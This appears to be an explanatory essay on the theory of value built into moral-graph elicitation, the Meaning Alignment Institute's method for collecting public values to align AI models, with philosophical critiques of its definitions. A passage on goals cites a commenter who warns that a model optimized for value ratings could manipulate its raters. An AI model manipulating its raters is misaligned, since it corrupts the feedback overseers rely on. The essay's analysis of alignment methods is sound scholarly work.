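# The theory of value built into moral-graph elicitation

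## How does moral-graph elicitation work, and where does a theory of value enter it?

Moral-graph elicitation is a method for asking the public which values should guide an AI model's answers. A chatbot interviews each participant about what matters in a difficult situation, a language model condenses the interview into a short "values card", and participants then judge which cards are wiser. The resulting network of cards joined by arrows is the moral graph, which developers could use to train a model. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a non-profit, created the method in 2023 and first ran it that year with 500 Americans.

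The institute wanted to collect the values that it believes underlie people's views on what the model should do, whereas an ordinary opinion poll would count the views themselves. It therefore had to decide what a value is before the first interview.

### Origin and purpose

Joe Edelman and Oliver Klingefjord were the main writers of the first public description, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* (2023). Edelman, whom the podcast Clearer Thinking introduces as a philosopher, sociologist and entrepreneur, had also co-founded the Center for Humane Technology. Ryan Lowe advised on that text and then co-wrote the main paper, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024). He did most of his share while a researcher at OpenAI, which funded the work. The 2023 name, democratic fine-tuning, covered both collecting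 values and training a model on them. The 2024 paper named the collecting part moral-graph elicitation and left the training for later.

The money came from a competition announced in May 2023, when OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public decide what rules AI systems should follow. Each winning team had to involve at least 500 people and publish a report by 20 October. Nearly 1,000 applicants competed, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). The call described a democratic process only by its form, in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates, and decides by some transparent method. OpenAI added that it cared less about the particular answers than about better ways of reaching them. Although OpenAI had asked for rules, the institute chose to collect values.

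The designers' larger worry, beyond the competition's, was that a model could cause harm while doing what its operator wants. Much alignment research aims at "operator intent", which means building a model that does what the person running it wants. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of a political campaign. A model may serve one party's wish to win votes but, under pressure from rival campaigns, end up producing persuasion so powerful that it damages public debate. The launch post adds that soldiers have refused to launch nuclear weapons and fund managers have turned down dishonest profits, and that putting an obedient system in their place would remove that check. The institute calls such systems "artificial sociopaths".

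So a model needs some guide beyond its operator's wishes, and Klingefjord and colleagues criticize the two main ways of supplying one. In the first, reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid workers compare pairs of answers, and developers then train the model to give the kind of answer the workers preferred. Klingefjord and colleagues object that the workers are few, that an even smaller group of employees instructs them, and that an outsider cannot tell from a rating which value motivated it. They acknowledge that a developer could use the same technique with a more legitimate set of raters.

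The other way is to write the model a constitution, a short list of principles against which a model compares possible answers to produce training data. Here the complaint is vagueness. "Freedom" may mean one thing to you and another to me, as Klingefjord (2024), in *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, told his audience, and the word does not settle when or how it applies. Putting the drafting to the public did not cure this, in the designers' view. Anthropic had gathered principles through Polis, a platform where people submit statements and vote on one another's, and the statements that did well included "The AI should be fun" and "Choose the response that has the most good qualities". The institute thought that models would need something closer to case law, with its millions of court opinions and precedents. (This was a complaint about the short constitutions of 2023.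 Claude, Anthropic's model, has since been given a new one, which Klingefjord discussed on the Meaning Alignment Institute's blog in February 2026.)

Klingefjord and colleagues want an alignment target, which they define as a data structure that developers can turn into a training objective. They argue that a good target is fine-grained enough to give real guidance, generalizable to unforeseen situations, scalable (more participants make it wiser), robust against manipulation, considered legitimate by the people it affects, and auditable by them.

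### The steps, from question to ranking

A participant begins with a contentious message that somebody might send to ChatGPT. The 2023 trial offered a choice of three:

- Abortion: a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do.
- Parenting: the parent of a ten-year-old who refuses to do homework and spends all his time at the computer asks how to make him behave.
- Weapons: a user asks for a description of the weapons that the rioters of January 6th used.

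The participant says what ChatGPT should *consider* when it replies to the message, rather than writing a reply. The institute expected more agreement on this slightly more abstract question, since two people can want different answers for the girl and still want ChatGPT to take some of the same things into account.

A chatbot that the designers built on GPT-4 then interviews the participant. People rarely describe their values in the form the process needs. They offer goals, rules or slogans instead, so the designers gave the chatbot four lines of questioning. It can ask what the participant pays attention to when making similar choices, what good thing a rule is there to protect, or for a story from the participant's own life. If no story comes to mind, it can ask about somebody the participant admires. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report on the trial,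 gives an example. A participant might say that the girl should talk to her local religious leader. The institute regards that as a rule, which may rest on the thought that she ought to have wise people in her life who can advise her well. Before the interview ends, the chatbot is supposed to check that what the participant attends to matters to them in its own right and not merely as a means to something else.

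A second prompt turns the conversation into a values card, which has a title, a one-sentence summary and a list of things to attend to. The list on "Igniting Curiosity", a card from the parenting scenario, includes moments when the user's eyes light up with interest, signs of genuine curiosity, and chances to guide the user towards their passions. Participants can ask for changes to their card until they are satisfied.

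Many people will say much the same thing, so the software merges duplicate cards to let the graph show when people share a value. Before a participant sees the new card, the program compares its list with those of cards already in the pool, using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. A language model then judges whether any close match is the same value. As written, the test is strict. Two people following the two lists would have to attend to exactly the same things, each card's author would have to feel that the other card fully captured their concern, the cards would need about the same level of detail, and both authors would have to consider any remaining difference an oversight. If the model finds a match, the participant sees the older card and says how well it fits. Some participants therefore receive a card that the model drafted from someone else's interview. In the trial,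 85 distinct cards remained.

Participants next look at a handful of cards from other people and mark the ones they think it wise for ChatGPT to consider. Then they compare values. A language model has meanwhile been grouping cards that might be more and less wise versions of one another, and for a pair of them it writes a short story about a person who used to live by one value and now lives by the other. The model first names something that both values are really about, then states what the person has come to understand about the first value, and finally explains how the items on the old list carry over to the new one. In one story, a parent who used to care about inspiring discipline realises that the point of discipline was always a sense of achievement and personal growth, and that curiosity can drive these more powerfully than discipline alone.

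Each participant reads three such stories, which the software picks because they are close to the participant's own concerns, and votes on whether the person in each story became wiser. The 2024 paper lists three possible answers: yes, no and not sure. The October 2023 report lists four answers, including a separate one for two values that are unrelated or parallel.

An arrow enters the graph when a majority agrees on it. The earlier report describes a stricter rule, under which the institute discarded an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way or if answers scattered too widely across the options. The trial produced 100 arrows. The designers chose the leading cards for each kind of situation using PageRank, which was first devised to rank web pages and also gives weight to indirect chains of votes.

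Training would come after this. For a given moment in a conversation, a developer would look up the best-ranked card for that kind of moment, and human raters or a language model would grade possible replies against the card's list. The 2024 paper only sketches this stage. *Wise AI*, Klingefjord's request for funds to carry it out, proposed training an open model within four to six months.

### The formal definition

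Klingefjord and colleagues write the moral graph as a collection of five sets:

G = (S, C, U, V, E)

- S is the set of scenarios, situations in which it is unclear how a model should behave. In the trial these were the three user messages.
- C is the set of moral contexts, short phrases that pick out a morally important aspect of a scenario, such as "When advising someone in distress". A language model generates them.
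- U is the set of users, here meaning the participants.
- V is the set of values, each in the form of a card, after the merging of duplicates.
- E is the set of edges, or arrows. Each one joins two cards and records that, in a particular context, a user thinks one wiser than the other.

The story about the parent, for example, concerns an edge from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity" in the context of motivating a child. The paper formally defines an edge as one user's judgement, but elsewhere uses the word for an arrow that most voters accepted.

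The 2023 launch post described a slightly different graph, in which V stood for votes. Each vote recorded that a user thought a consideration applied to a prompt, and the designers planned to combine the votes with the arrows to find the wisest considerations. The 2024 definition omits the separate votes and ranks each card by comparing it with other cards.

The paper also describes the whole process as a function:

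MGE: (S, U) → (C, V, E)

In the formula, moral-graph elicitation is a function that takes scenarios and people and returns contexts, cards and edges. The rule that turns these inputs into outputs includes the instructions for interviewing participants, merging cards and writing stories. Those instructions define what counts as a value and as wisdom, but the formula has no symbol for these definitions, so a quick reader could wrongly conclude that everything of moral interest in the output came from the participants.

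### Procedure and substance

Suppose the residents of an apartment block have money to spend on their courtyard, and they agree that each flat gets one vote and the most popular plan wins. This is a procedure, a rule about how to decide, and somebody who wants a vegetable garden can accept it as readily as somebody who wants a car park. But "a courtyard is above all a place for children to play" is a substantive commitment, a claim about what is good, and the gardener may well reject it.

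The two become harder to tell apart once someone writes the ballot question. If the ballot says "Which of these plans would be best for the children?", every flat still has one vote and the count can be honest, but a claim about what courtyards are for has already shaped the result. The gardener can vote, but the question leaves her no way to vote for what she thinks matters.

OpenAI's description of a democratic process is almost entirely procedural. It covers who takes part and how they reach a decision, but not what they should be asked to contribute. The institute had to decide this before it could write any prompts, and it did so at three points.

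One place a theory of value enters is the choice of what to record. A ballot records a preference between options, and Polis records agreement with a sentence. In moral-graph elicitation, the chatbot interviewer looks for criteria that a person attends to when making choices and regards as part of living well, and the card records only those criteria. The institute needed a view about what values are to tell the chatbot what to look for.

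The theory of value also determines what the process leaves out. It reflects a decision that a slogan is not a value, though the concern behind it may be. Participants arrive with strategies, goals, party lines and religious rules, and the chatbot questions them until they express something the theory counts as a value. According to the launch post, this "precise, and limited" definition of values lets the process sidestep ideological warfare.

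Finally, the institute defines one value as "wiser" than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second there, for instance because the first makes clear what was important in the second all along. The stories present each change of values as a gain of this sort, and participants vote on whether they agree, not on which of two cards they like more. The institute wrote in October 2023 that the arrows follow a theory of moral learning that it draws from the philosophers Charles Taylor, Ruth Chang and David Velleman.

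## What does the process count as a value?

Klingefjord and colleagues define values as criteria of choice that a person regards as part of living well. They had practical reasons for this definition. Participants had to understand what a value was, raters had to be able to use a value to judge a model's answer, and the designers needed a way to fit different people's values together.

They found little in the existing literature that would do all this. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, for instance, had described values as facts about what is good or bad and what kinds of things people ought to promote, which seemed to them too vague to work with. So they built their own definition in four steps, and the result is narrower than the starting point.

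### From a criterion to a card

Moral-graph elicitation defines values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental", a definition credited to Charles Taylor. If you are picking a restaurant where you can reconnect with a dear friend, you want it to be open and to allow the intimacy you hope for. Both are criteria, but only intimacy counts as a value, because it reflects something you want to "uphold, honor, or cherish". You care about the opening hours only because you can't eat in a restaurant that is shut.

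Klingefjord and colleagues use a Christian girl's question about abortion to show the advantage of specific criteria over slogans and abstract words. One person might start from the slogan "pro-choice" or the word "freedom". The matching criterion, from a participant in the trial, is whether a reply can encourage the girl to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda. A rater can judge a draft reply by this criterion much more easily than by "freedom".

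The second step concerns what people pay attention to when they choose. People rarely compare all their options at once. They make a series of smaller decisions, keeping one option and dropping another, and what they notice along the way shows which criteria they are using. An attentional policy is any criterion that a person pays attention to when choosing, including the opening hours. It is constitutive if the person considers attending to it part of living well, not merely instrumental, which again excludes the opening hours. The last step defines a value as a set of constitutive attentional policies that often go together in the same kind of choice. A values card lists the policies in this set.

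The paper's best illustration is a set of three cards that would all be called "honesty" in ordinary speech. Someone who lives by "Epistemic Humility" attends to doubts about a claim and to the difference between fact and speculation. Someone who lives by "Honest Exchange" attends to precise phrasings and to openings for the other person to share what they know. Someone who lives by "Embodied Authenticity" attends, among other things, to bodily sensations of openness or constriction, from which she can tell whether she fully endorses what she is saying.

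Three people dislike a friend's novel, and he asks each of them what they think of it. The first would warn him that she has read it only once and is no judge of thrillers. The second would choose words he couldn't misread and ask what he had been aiming at. The third would notice her own reluctance and tell him anyway. A poll that asked whether they valued honesty would get the same answer from all three. The elicitation format can distinguish their approaches to honesty, which seems to me a real advantage even if one doesn't accept the rest of the theory.

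### Sources of meaning

Edelman's earlier writings explain why *attending* to something has to be part of living well, when the restaurant example required only that the thing itself matter. Klingefjord and colleagues leave the interview prompt out of their paper for brevity and refer readers to the Meaning Alignment Institute's open-source repository. For the distinction behind the prompt, a footnote in the institute's launch post cites *Chapter 1. Crowding Out* of Values-Based Data Science & Design, an online textbook by Edelman.

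The textbook uses "values" and "sources of meaning" interchangeably. A source of meaning, such as honesty or courage, is a way of going about things, whereas a goal or a fear concerns an outcome. Edelman also excludes other people's expectations, internalized expectations, and wishes to change what others expect of one another, among which he counts ideological commitments. His test for a value depends partly on how it feels. Values-Based Data Science & Design describes values as "coulds" more than "shoulds", in that remembering a neglected value makes you feel excited to try it out rather than obliged. Edelman thinks it is often a good idea to give up internalized expectations altogether.

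*Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (Edelman, 2021) argues against the habit, common in economics, of treating what people choose as evidence of what benefits them. People may choose a car because they can no longer get to work without one. Edelman therefore looks at how someone came to be considering those options. When he says something witty to colleagues, he has picked one remark over others, but he had already decided to look for witty things to say, and he thinks this earlier decision reveals more about him. It also involves a tradeoff, since the attention he gives to wit is not available for tact.

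People adopt such policies for different reasons. Some make an instrumental judgement, like a driver who watches the road to avoid crashing or an employee who speaks carefully because the boss fires anyone who is imprecise. Edelman contrasts these with a person who opens up to a friend about a struggle, finds the friendship more intimate, the conversation easier and the friend unexpectedly helpful, and concludes that honesty is part of good friendship. Edelman calls this a constitutive judgement, in which the benefits are real but serve as evidence for a claim about what makes up a good relationship.

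Edelman suggests some questions for telling the two kinds apart. Would a person drop the habit if she could get the same benefits without it? Does she keep checking whether it works while she is doing it? If she had a clone, would she have the clone do it for her? Most people would let a clone do their driving, for example, but few would have one be honest with their friends for them. Edelman reports that the answers to these questions almost always agree, though he gives no data. He also left open whether anyone could run such interviews on a large scale, and two years later the institute used GPT-4 to conduct them.

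The clone question may exclude what a person cares about most. Edelman imagines Janet, who takes a soul-crushing job because it is the only way her children can eat. He would accept her choice as an expression of her values if she had been searching for ways to take responsibility for her family, but would put it down to a tough situation if she was desperately trying to feed them. He reasonably wants to avoid giving employers credit for choices that people make under pressure. But feeding her children is presumably what Janet cares about most. She might well let a clone earn the money, and that would be no evidence that she cares any less about feeding them.

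"Will my children eat?" looks like a value by the first definition, because it concerns people Janet cherishes. It may not be one by the later definitions, unless she also thinks that attending to the question is part of living well. The later definitions have moved from what is worth having to what is worth paying attention to, though Klingefjord and colleagues present them as a sharper version of the first. Someone who cares mostly about how things turn out for other people has less to put on a card than someone who cares about how she acts.

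Edelman was aware that the line is hard to draw. In Values-Based Data Science & Design's *Two Things Oft Called Values*, an early draft that he later replaced, he doubted that anyone could systematically separate instrumental from intrinsic values. He tried instead to separate policies with one definite purpose from policies with many scattered benefits that the person does not keep track of. The same draft admits two cases that the attention account misses:

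- Brenda watches a bird at the feeder and suddenly sees the two of them as fellow explorers of what it is like to be alive. She finds this profoundly meaningful but has no idea how to repeat it, so she has no policy.
- Carla is so good at being vulnerable with friends that she never thinks about it. She has the habit without the attention.

Edelman replies that Brenda will in time learn to live out what began as a fleeting experience, and that for every Carla there will be somebody for whom vulnerability still takes attention, so interviews with enough people will capture it. This is a fair answer for a project meant to give a collective picture, but a weaker one for Carla herself, because the better she has learned something, the less likely it is to appear on her card.

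The 2024 paper also leaves this unsettled, conceding in a footnote that the distinction between intrinsic and instrumental values is "a bit vague" and leaving its defence for elsewhere. In the interview, a language model therefore has to apply a distinction that the process's designers have not defined exactly.

### What the designers borrowed, and what they added

Taylor's essay "What Is Human Agency?" (1977) starts from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's observation that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. Taylor adds that people can assess their desires in two ways. In weak evaluation, wanting something is enough for me to judge it good. If I give up a swim to have lunch, it's because I can't have both, and there was nothing wrong with wanting the swim. In strong evaluation, I judge the worth of the desire itself. If I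 feel like slipping away from a friend in trouble, I may refuse because it would be cowardly, even if leaving wouldn't conflict with anything else I want.

Klingefjord and colleagues take from Taylor the idea that values are a language for describing options as, for example, noble or mundane. They define a meaningful choice as one in which constitutive attentional policies play a major role, and they explain it with contrasts like Taylor's between virtuous and vicious, profound and superficial, and noble and base.

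The moral-graph paper presents "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental" as Taylor's definition of values, but the phrase is at best a loose paraphrase. Edelman, not Taylor, defines values as lists of things to attend to, each paired with a kind of choice, and acknowledges the change. Edelman observes that philosophers usually treat values as criteria or attitudes, and suggests that one can redescribe a criterion as something a person does when choosing.

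The process leaves out much of two parts of Taylor's account of strong evaluation. In that account, evaluative words come in opposed pairs, and nobody could understand courage without some idea of cowardice. The three honesty cards are almost entirely about what to look for, with very little about what would be shameful. A strong evaluator also believes she is answering to a standard that would hold even if she stopped caring about it. The institute's definition requires only that the person consider the value part of living well, which is easier to establish in a fifteen-minute chat and requires the institute to assume less.

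David Velleman's *Practical Reflection* (1989) is a smaller influence. Velleman argues, roughly, that people want to make sense to themselves and so tend to do what they can understand themselves as doing. Edelman credits him, in an endnote to the early draft of *Values-Based Data Science & Design*, with the idea that people's self-understanding, including their values, is a tool for making choices. He traces the link between criteria and action, in the same note, to the psychologist James Gibson, who held that people perceive their surroundings in terms of what they can do there. Gibson's influence is easy to see on the cards, where many items are "opportunities", "openings" or "moments".

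The account of attention rests on research into how people search for options. In one of the papers that Klingefjord and colleagues cite, Adam Morris and three co-authors (2021) studied how a few possibilities come to mind out of the enormous number available. They found that people first think of options that have served them well in the past, even when that past success is irrelevant to the present choice, and then compare those few by criteria that suit the situation. This supports the designers' view that much of the valuing happens before the final decision.

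It also makes attention a less direct guide to what someone holds dear. If I always think first of the restaurant where I had a good meal last year, that tells you about my habits. The interview therefore depends heavily on its check that a policy is constitutive, because knowing what a person notices is not enough. (Morris and his co-authors were not writing about the institute. The difficulty follows from their results.)

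### When are two cards the same value?

If a value is a set of things to attend to, two people share a value when they attend to the same things. The strict test for merging duplicate cards follows from this definition. Klingefjord and colleagues want values to be specific enough that reporting a shared value is informative.

The Meaning Alignment Institute started with a different rule. In its 2023 launch post, it counted two values as identical if they would lead to the same choices in the same situation, even if they were worded differently. Suppose two doctors both tell a patient that she is dying. One is thinking of the plans she may want to make, and the other feels that he cannot look her in the face and pretend. Under the 2023 rule, they share a value, at least in this situation, but under the 2024 rule they have two different values.

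The reverse case, in which people with different priorities share a card, is more troubling. Two doctors may attend to exactly the same things, say the patient's fear and her wish to know, but disagree about which matters more, so one tells her tonight and the other waits until morning. Their lists would be identical. In a short account of its tools, the Meaning Alignment Institute claims that a card contains the nuances of how a value balances concerns, but the items on the honesty cards have no order or weights. Unless the wording of an item happens to settle which concern matters more, the doctors could end up sharing a card, and the graph would show them as agreeing.

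After the trial, the designers asked participants about the merges, and 95% felt that the merged value represented them well. Klingefjord and colleagues believe that further tweaks could raise this to 99%. The figure is somewhat encouraging, since a clumsy merging rule would have annoyed people. But they do not report how many people answered, and someone can feel well represented by a card without holding exactly the value its author held. Both doctors could honestly have approved the same card. A participant who received an older card had also never seen the draft from her own interview, so she had nothing to compare it with.

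### People who do not evaluate their lives this way

In "Identity and Strong and Weak Evaluation" (1990), the philosopher Owen Flanagan criticized Taylor for treating strong evaluation as close to a requirement for being a full human agent. Flanagan objected that this asks for too much reflection, and that people can have a secure identity and live decently without often ranking their desires as noble or base. He wrote decades before moral-graph elicitation existed, but his objection applies to it too. A method for finding what people regard as part of living well may suit those who are used to thinking about their lives in such terms, who may well be more educated or more religious than others.

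Edelman conceded in 2021 that information about people's values requires more introspection and articulacy than information about their preferences, and is much harder to verify. In its launch post, the Meaning Alignment Institute likewise warns that the process may favor introspective people over others.

Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% of participants in the trial got as far as a values card, including people who began with a slogan. I don't think this answers Flanagan's point, because a language model asked the questions and wrote the cards, and it would presumably write a plausible card for somebody who had never thought about the matter before the conversation.

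A better reply is that the institute asks for less than Taylor did. Participants need only recall a choice, mention what they noticed, and have some sense that their lives would be poorer if they stopped noticing it. They don't have to call anything noble. Edelman's test questions don't require eloquence either. A man who has never reflected on friendship can still say that he wouldn't want a clone to visit his brother in hospital. The institute's idea of a value is therefore thinner than Taylor's, though more people probably satisfy it. This also means that the designers can't rely on Taylor's authority to show that what they collect is deep.

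### Can a card hold "never lie"?

A woman's belief that she must never lie might not fit on a card. This worry comes from general moral philosophy, where Kant is the best-known defender of such a strict rule, and not from any published critic of the process.

Part of an honest person's honesty easily fits the process's idea of a value. When she is about to speak, she can ask herself whether what she is going to say is false. She uses this criterion in choosing what to say, and she does not hold it for its usefulness. It also makes sense to say that she upholds or honours honesty. Even if she is like Carla, who is so truthful that lying never occurs to her, an interviewer could probably still elicit the criterion by asking about a time when somebody else would have lied.

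The "never" is harder to capture in a card. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether his dog suffered before it died. The chatbot has been told that the dog did suffer, but it gently answers that the dog felt nothing. The rest of the reply is open and carefully phrased, and it invites him to talk. A rater using the list for "Honest Exchange" would find most of what the list describes and might mark the reply highly, but the woman would reject it because it contains a false statement. None of the three honesty cards has an item that simply rules out saying what one believes to be false, although "Embodied Authenticity" comes close with its item about moments when words clash with an inner sense of truth.

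The process may also lose her reason. She may think that a lie wrongs the person who hears it, however it affects the liar's own life, and that this holds even for people who find nothing meaningful in honesty. If asked whether attending to truthfulness is part of living well, she can sincerely agree, but her answer would be about her own life and would leave out the wrong done to the other person, which was her reason.

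The test in the textbook, Values-Based Data Science & Design, is even less favorable to her. Her rule feels like a "should", so an interviewer following the book would suspect an internalized norm. Taylor's strong evaluation has no such restriction, since a person can refuse to lie because lying is base without feeling any excitement about it. The 2024 paper does not repeat the "could" test, and its definitions would count her rule as a value, so the result would depend on which version the interviewer followed.

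One participant in the trial gave a prohibition of this kind. She answered the abortion question by citing the commandment against killing and called abortion murder. Her card, "Religious Adherence", listed feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions in line with the user's religious beliefs, situations in which those beliefs guide the user's decisions, and the consequences of not adhering to them. The list did not mention abortion or killing. She approved the card, with the reservation that it should apply only to fellow Christians.

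The institute's best answer is that this was a poor card and a better one was possible. The card "Embodied Authenticity" calls for speaking from the heart "even when it feels risky or difficult", so a card can express how firmly someone holds to something. The woman's card could include "statements I believe to be false, which I will not make even to spare someone pain". Living well need not be selfish either, and many people would say that keeping faith with others is most of it. The institute could add that her bare rule leaves many questions open, such as what to do about a true sentence that she knows will mislead. Someone who attends to how her words may be misunderstood has an answer to that question.

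I find this mostly convincing about what the duty requires, but less convincing about how binding it is. Even with the better wording, a rater who adds up a reply's marks on each item could let four good marks outweigh one lie. To follow the woman's rule, the rater would have to reject any reply that contains a lie, however well it does on the other items, and a values card has nowhere to say that one item overrides the rest.

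## What does the process exclude, and on what grounds?

The process excludes means to an end, goals, rules, norms and political positions, however sincerely a participant holds them, because they don't meet the institute's definition of a value. A participant who tells the chatbot that abortion is murder, for example, has not yet said anything the institute wants to record.

The institute excludes such answers partly because it thinks people agree more about what underlies them than about the answers themselves, and partly because it wants a graph that slogans and campaigns can't easily sway. Klingefjord and colleagues also believe values are closer to "what we really care about" than goals or preferences are.

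To illustrate the alternative it proposes, the paper restates each of two opposed views of abortion in four ways. The criteria in the last column came from trial participants.

| Preferred policy | Rule | Value in the broad sense | Criteria of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing abortion policies | "Pro-choice" | Freedom, agency | Can the reply encourage her to choose for herself, without another agenda? Can it help her find actions that affirm her autonomy? |
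| Right-wing abortion policies | "Follow the word of the religious leader" | Authority, tradition | Can the reply help her find wiser, more experienced people in her life? Can it help her see her life as someone older would? |

Few people would object to anything in the last column, but it represents the pro-choice view better than the opposing one. Someone who followed the upper criteria would leave the decision to the girl, which is most of what "pro-choice" means. The lower criteria omit the main reason many people oppose abortion, which is that they think it kills somebody. A wise older relative might well advise the girl to have an abortion. The belief that abortion kills somebody was already missing from the second column, where the counterpart of "pro-choice" is obedience to a religious leader, not "pro-life".

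### Means to an end

Edelman believes that instrumental criteria and values differ in kind. In an essay in Values-Based Data Science & Design, he gives the example of shopping for breakfast. He watches the cost only because money is tight this month, but his life would seem diminished if he never attended to the taste.

Christine Korsgaard's "Two Distinctions in Goodness" (1983) separates two questions that people tend to confuse: whether we value something as an end or as a means, and whether its value comes from itself or from something else. Klingefjord and colleagues blur the two questions when they look for things that the chooser finds "intrinsically" beautiful, good or true. An interview can establish whether a participant values something as an end or as a means, but not where its value comes from.

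In "Rethinking Intrinsic Value" (1998), Shelly Kagan argued that a thing's usefulness can itself be a reason to value it as an end. One of his examples is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. We may value it for its own sake because of what Lincoln did with it.

Neither philosopher was writing about moral-graph elicitation, but Kagan's point raises a problem for Edelman's test questions. A surgeon scrubs her hands to prevent infection. If infection no longer existed, she would stop, so by Edelman's test her attention to cleanliness is instrumental. She may still regard it as a large part of being a good surgeon. The definition excludes only what is *merely* instrumental, so a generous interviewer would accept her policy. A stricter one wouldn't, and the definition gives no way to decide which of them is right.

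This filter also removes some things a good answer needs. A participant might want ChatGPT to tell the pregnant girl what an abortion costs, how many weeks she has left to decide, and whether her parents have to know. These are all means, so the chatbot would presumably steer the participant towards something more general about informed choices. The institute could fairly reply that a capable model would already mention such facts, and that the graph is meant for questions the facts don't settle.

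In the essay, Edelman makes the more troubling suggestion that votes driven by instrumental concerns "should perhaps count differently" from votes based on meaningful choices. People who are short of money have more instrumental concerns, so a rule that gave such votes less weight would reduce their influence the most. Moral-graph elicitation has no such rule, but a participant whose main concern is what things cost will have trouble expressing it on a values card.

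### Goals

Edelman excludes goals because they concern outcomes. You can break a goal into smaller goals, make plans and estimate your chances. But he notes elsewhere in Values-Based Data Science & Design that people can have goals and values at the same time. Someone can enter a salary negotiation hoping for a particular result and also wanting to be courageous. An interviewer who followed the book would record only the wish to be courageous.

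Many psychologists have used the word "value" for what Edelman leaves out. *Ecological Values Theory* criticizes researchers for portraying values as beliefs about "desirable, trans-situational goals". By that definition, ending child poverty could be one of a person's values. It could appear on a values card only as something to look out for, such as signs that a child lacks necessities.

Klingefjord and colleagues give a further reason, which concerns training. If developers optimize a model heavily for a goal that only approximates what people want, the model may achieve the goal without giving people what they want. They argue that this is less likely with values, because values are a closer approximation.

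A LessWrong commenter on *New paper on aligning AI with human values* praised the paper but rejected this argument, saying that a model heavily optimized for high ratings on particular values would still have an incentive to manipulate its raters. The commenter thought the method works because a prompted language model stays anchored in ordinary human writing and pursues the values only mildly. If the commenter is right, leaving out goals does little to make a model safer, although the cards may still describe what people care about better than a list of goals would.

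### Rules and norms

The Meaning Alignment Institute explains in its October 2023 report that religious rules and slogans often exist to honor or protect an underlying value, usually one that many other people would share, so the chatbot asks participants what good a rule serves.

According to a footnote, there is not always a value beneath a rule, and the chatbot then "tends to find something else that really matters to the user". This is a large concession, because to ask what good a rule enables is to assume that rules exist for the sake of some good, and people who base morality on divine command deny that. Someone who refuses pork because God forbade it may believe that the command needs no further purpose. If the chatbot finds instead that she loves cooking for her family on feast days, her card may be true of her, but it no longer has anything to do with the rule.

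Edelman excludes norms for a different reason, which is that worrying about what others expect can leave no room for what a person finds meaningful. He still writes, in Values-Based Data Science & Design's *Crowding Out*, that norms let people plan around one another, and he advises against ignoring expectations that others really have. A field guide in the same work counts honesty as a personal value only when a person finds it inspiring as a way to live, and not when she is honest because it benefits her, because her position requires it, or because she wants to show others how to behave.

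This is difficult to apply to a doctor who asks for a patient's consent before operating. Asking for consent is a professional norm and often a legal duty, yet Klingefjord and colleagues list informed consent among the special values of medicine. They could defend this with the reasoning in Edelman's 2021 paper. He counts intellectual humility among a scientist's values because it is both meaningful to scientists and necessary to science, and he leaves out whatever the scientist does merely to get tenure. By the same reasoning, informed consent is a value for a doctor who considers it part of good medicine, but only a norm for one who wants a signature in case of a lawsuit, though that doctor still owes it to the patient to ask.

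Norms seem to have a larger place in the institute's later work. Edelman, Lowe, Klingefjord and many academic co-authors argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that AI systems and institutions need to be aligned together. In the Jim Rutt Show episode *Joe Edelman on Full-Stack AI Alignment*, the host contrasts preferences with Edelman's "ideas of values and norms".

### Ideological statements

Klingefjord and colleagues call a belief or statement ideological if it "aims at justifying one social order or political arrangement over another". Their examples are "Defund the Police" and "Abortion is Murder".

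The process filters out such statements mainly to make the graph robust. A rousing speech can get people to repeat a slogan overnight, but only someone who regularly lives by a value knows what it is like to attend to the things on its card. According to the October 2023 report, a new slogan, aspirational vision or social norm is therefore unlikely to enter the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues limit this claim to well-meaning people, such as those who have picked up a phrase about an issue they haven't thought much about, and leave deliberate manipulation for later work.

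The designers tested whether people who arrive with a slogan resent this treatment. They had a language model rate how ideological each participant's first message was, from 1 to 5, and compared the ratings with survey answers about whether the values that participants submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. They found no correlation, and most participants agreed that the values did. This is some evidence that participants don't experience the filter as censorship, though it can't show that the slogan and the card mean the same thing.

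The definition itself is less satisfactory. "Abortion is murder" doesn't clearly fit it, because it is primarily a claim about what happens in an abortion, and a person can believe it without favoring any particular law. "Slavery should be abolished" fits, because it is meant to justify one social order over another. So do the claim that everyone has rights no government may take away and the case for letting people vote out their rulers. The institute's own launch post is also ideological by this definition, because it argues that a massive public process, not a small team at OpenAI, should determine what counts as wisdom in a model.

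Nothing in the definition depends on whether the order is just or the argument sound. Terry Eagleton's *Ideology* (1991), one of the works that Klingefjord and colleagues cite for it, also discusses narrower definitions, on which ideological ideas must be false or must serve a ruling group. Those would spare the abolitionist. The instructions for rating first messages are broader in another direction, since they count strong normative judgments about the lives of others and any aim to persuade the reader. Frederick Douglass would have scored close to 5. (No published critic appears to have raised this objection to the definition.)

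The institute reasonably answers that "ideological" need not be an insult. In *Crowding Out*, Edelman lists anti-racism alongside libertarianism and Marxism, but says people sometimes need to create or spread ideologies. He denies only that ideologies are sources of meaning. According to an appendix to the 2024 paper, people often adopt an ideology because of their values, and the interview keeps those values. One person may think organizations should have no hierarchy because he values hearing out people without power. Another may agree because she values efficiency and thinks large hierarchies are wasteful. A third may have given in to peer pressure, in which case there may be no value to record.

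### What happens to a claim about justice

So the process keeps the abolitionist's values but excludes his abolitionism. Whether that matters depends on how much of his position is already in his values.

In the 1790s, many British opponents of slavery stopped buying sugar from the West Indies. An interviewer who asked one of them about his choices might have produced an excellent card, perhaps one that listed signs that his comforts depended on somebody else's misery and moments when buying something would make him a party to cruelty. A model that followed this card would give a shopper good advice about sugar. But if someone asked the model whether Parliament should abolish the slave trade, it could not find the man's answer in the card, even though he cared about that question most.

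The card would also leave out the man's reason, much as a card would for the woman who thinks that a lie wrongs the person who hears it. The man believed that a planter had the same duty to free the people in his fields whether or not the planter felt uneasy about slavery. A planter could sincerely reply to the card that he found meaning in other things. People could argue with the man's original claim, and be wrong about it, but a card only reports what matters to someone, which leaves much less to argue about. That is part of why cards cause so little conflict.

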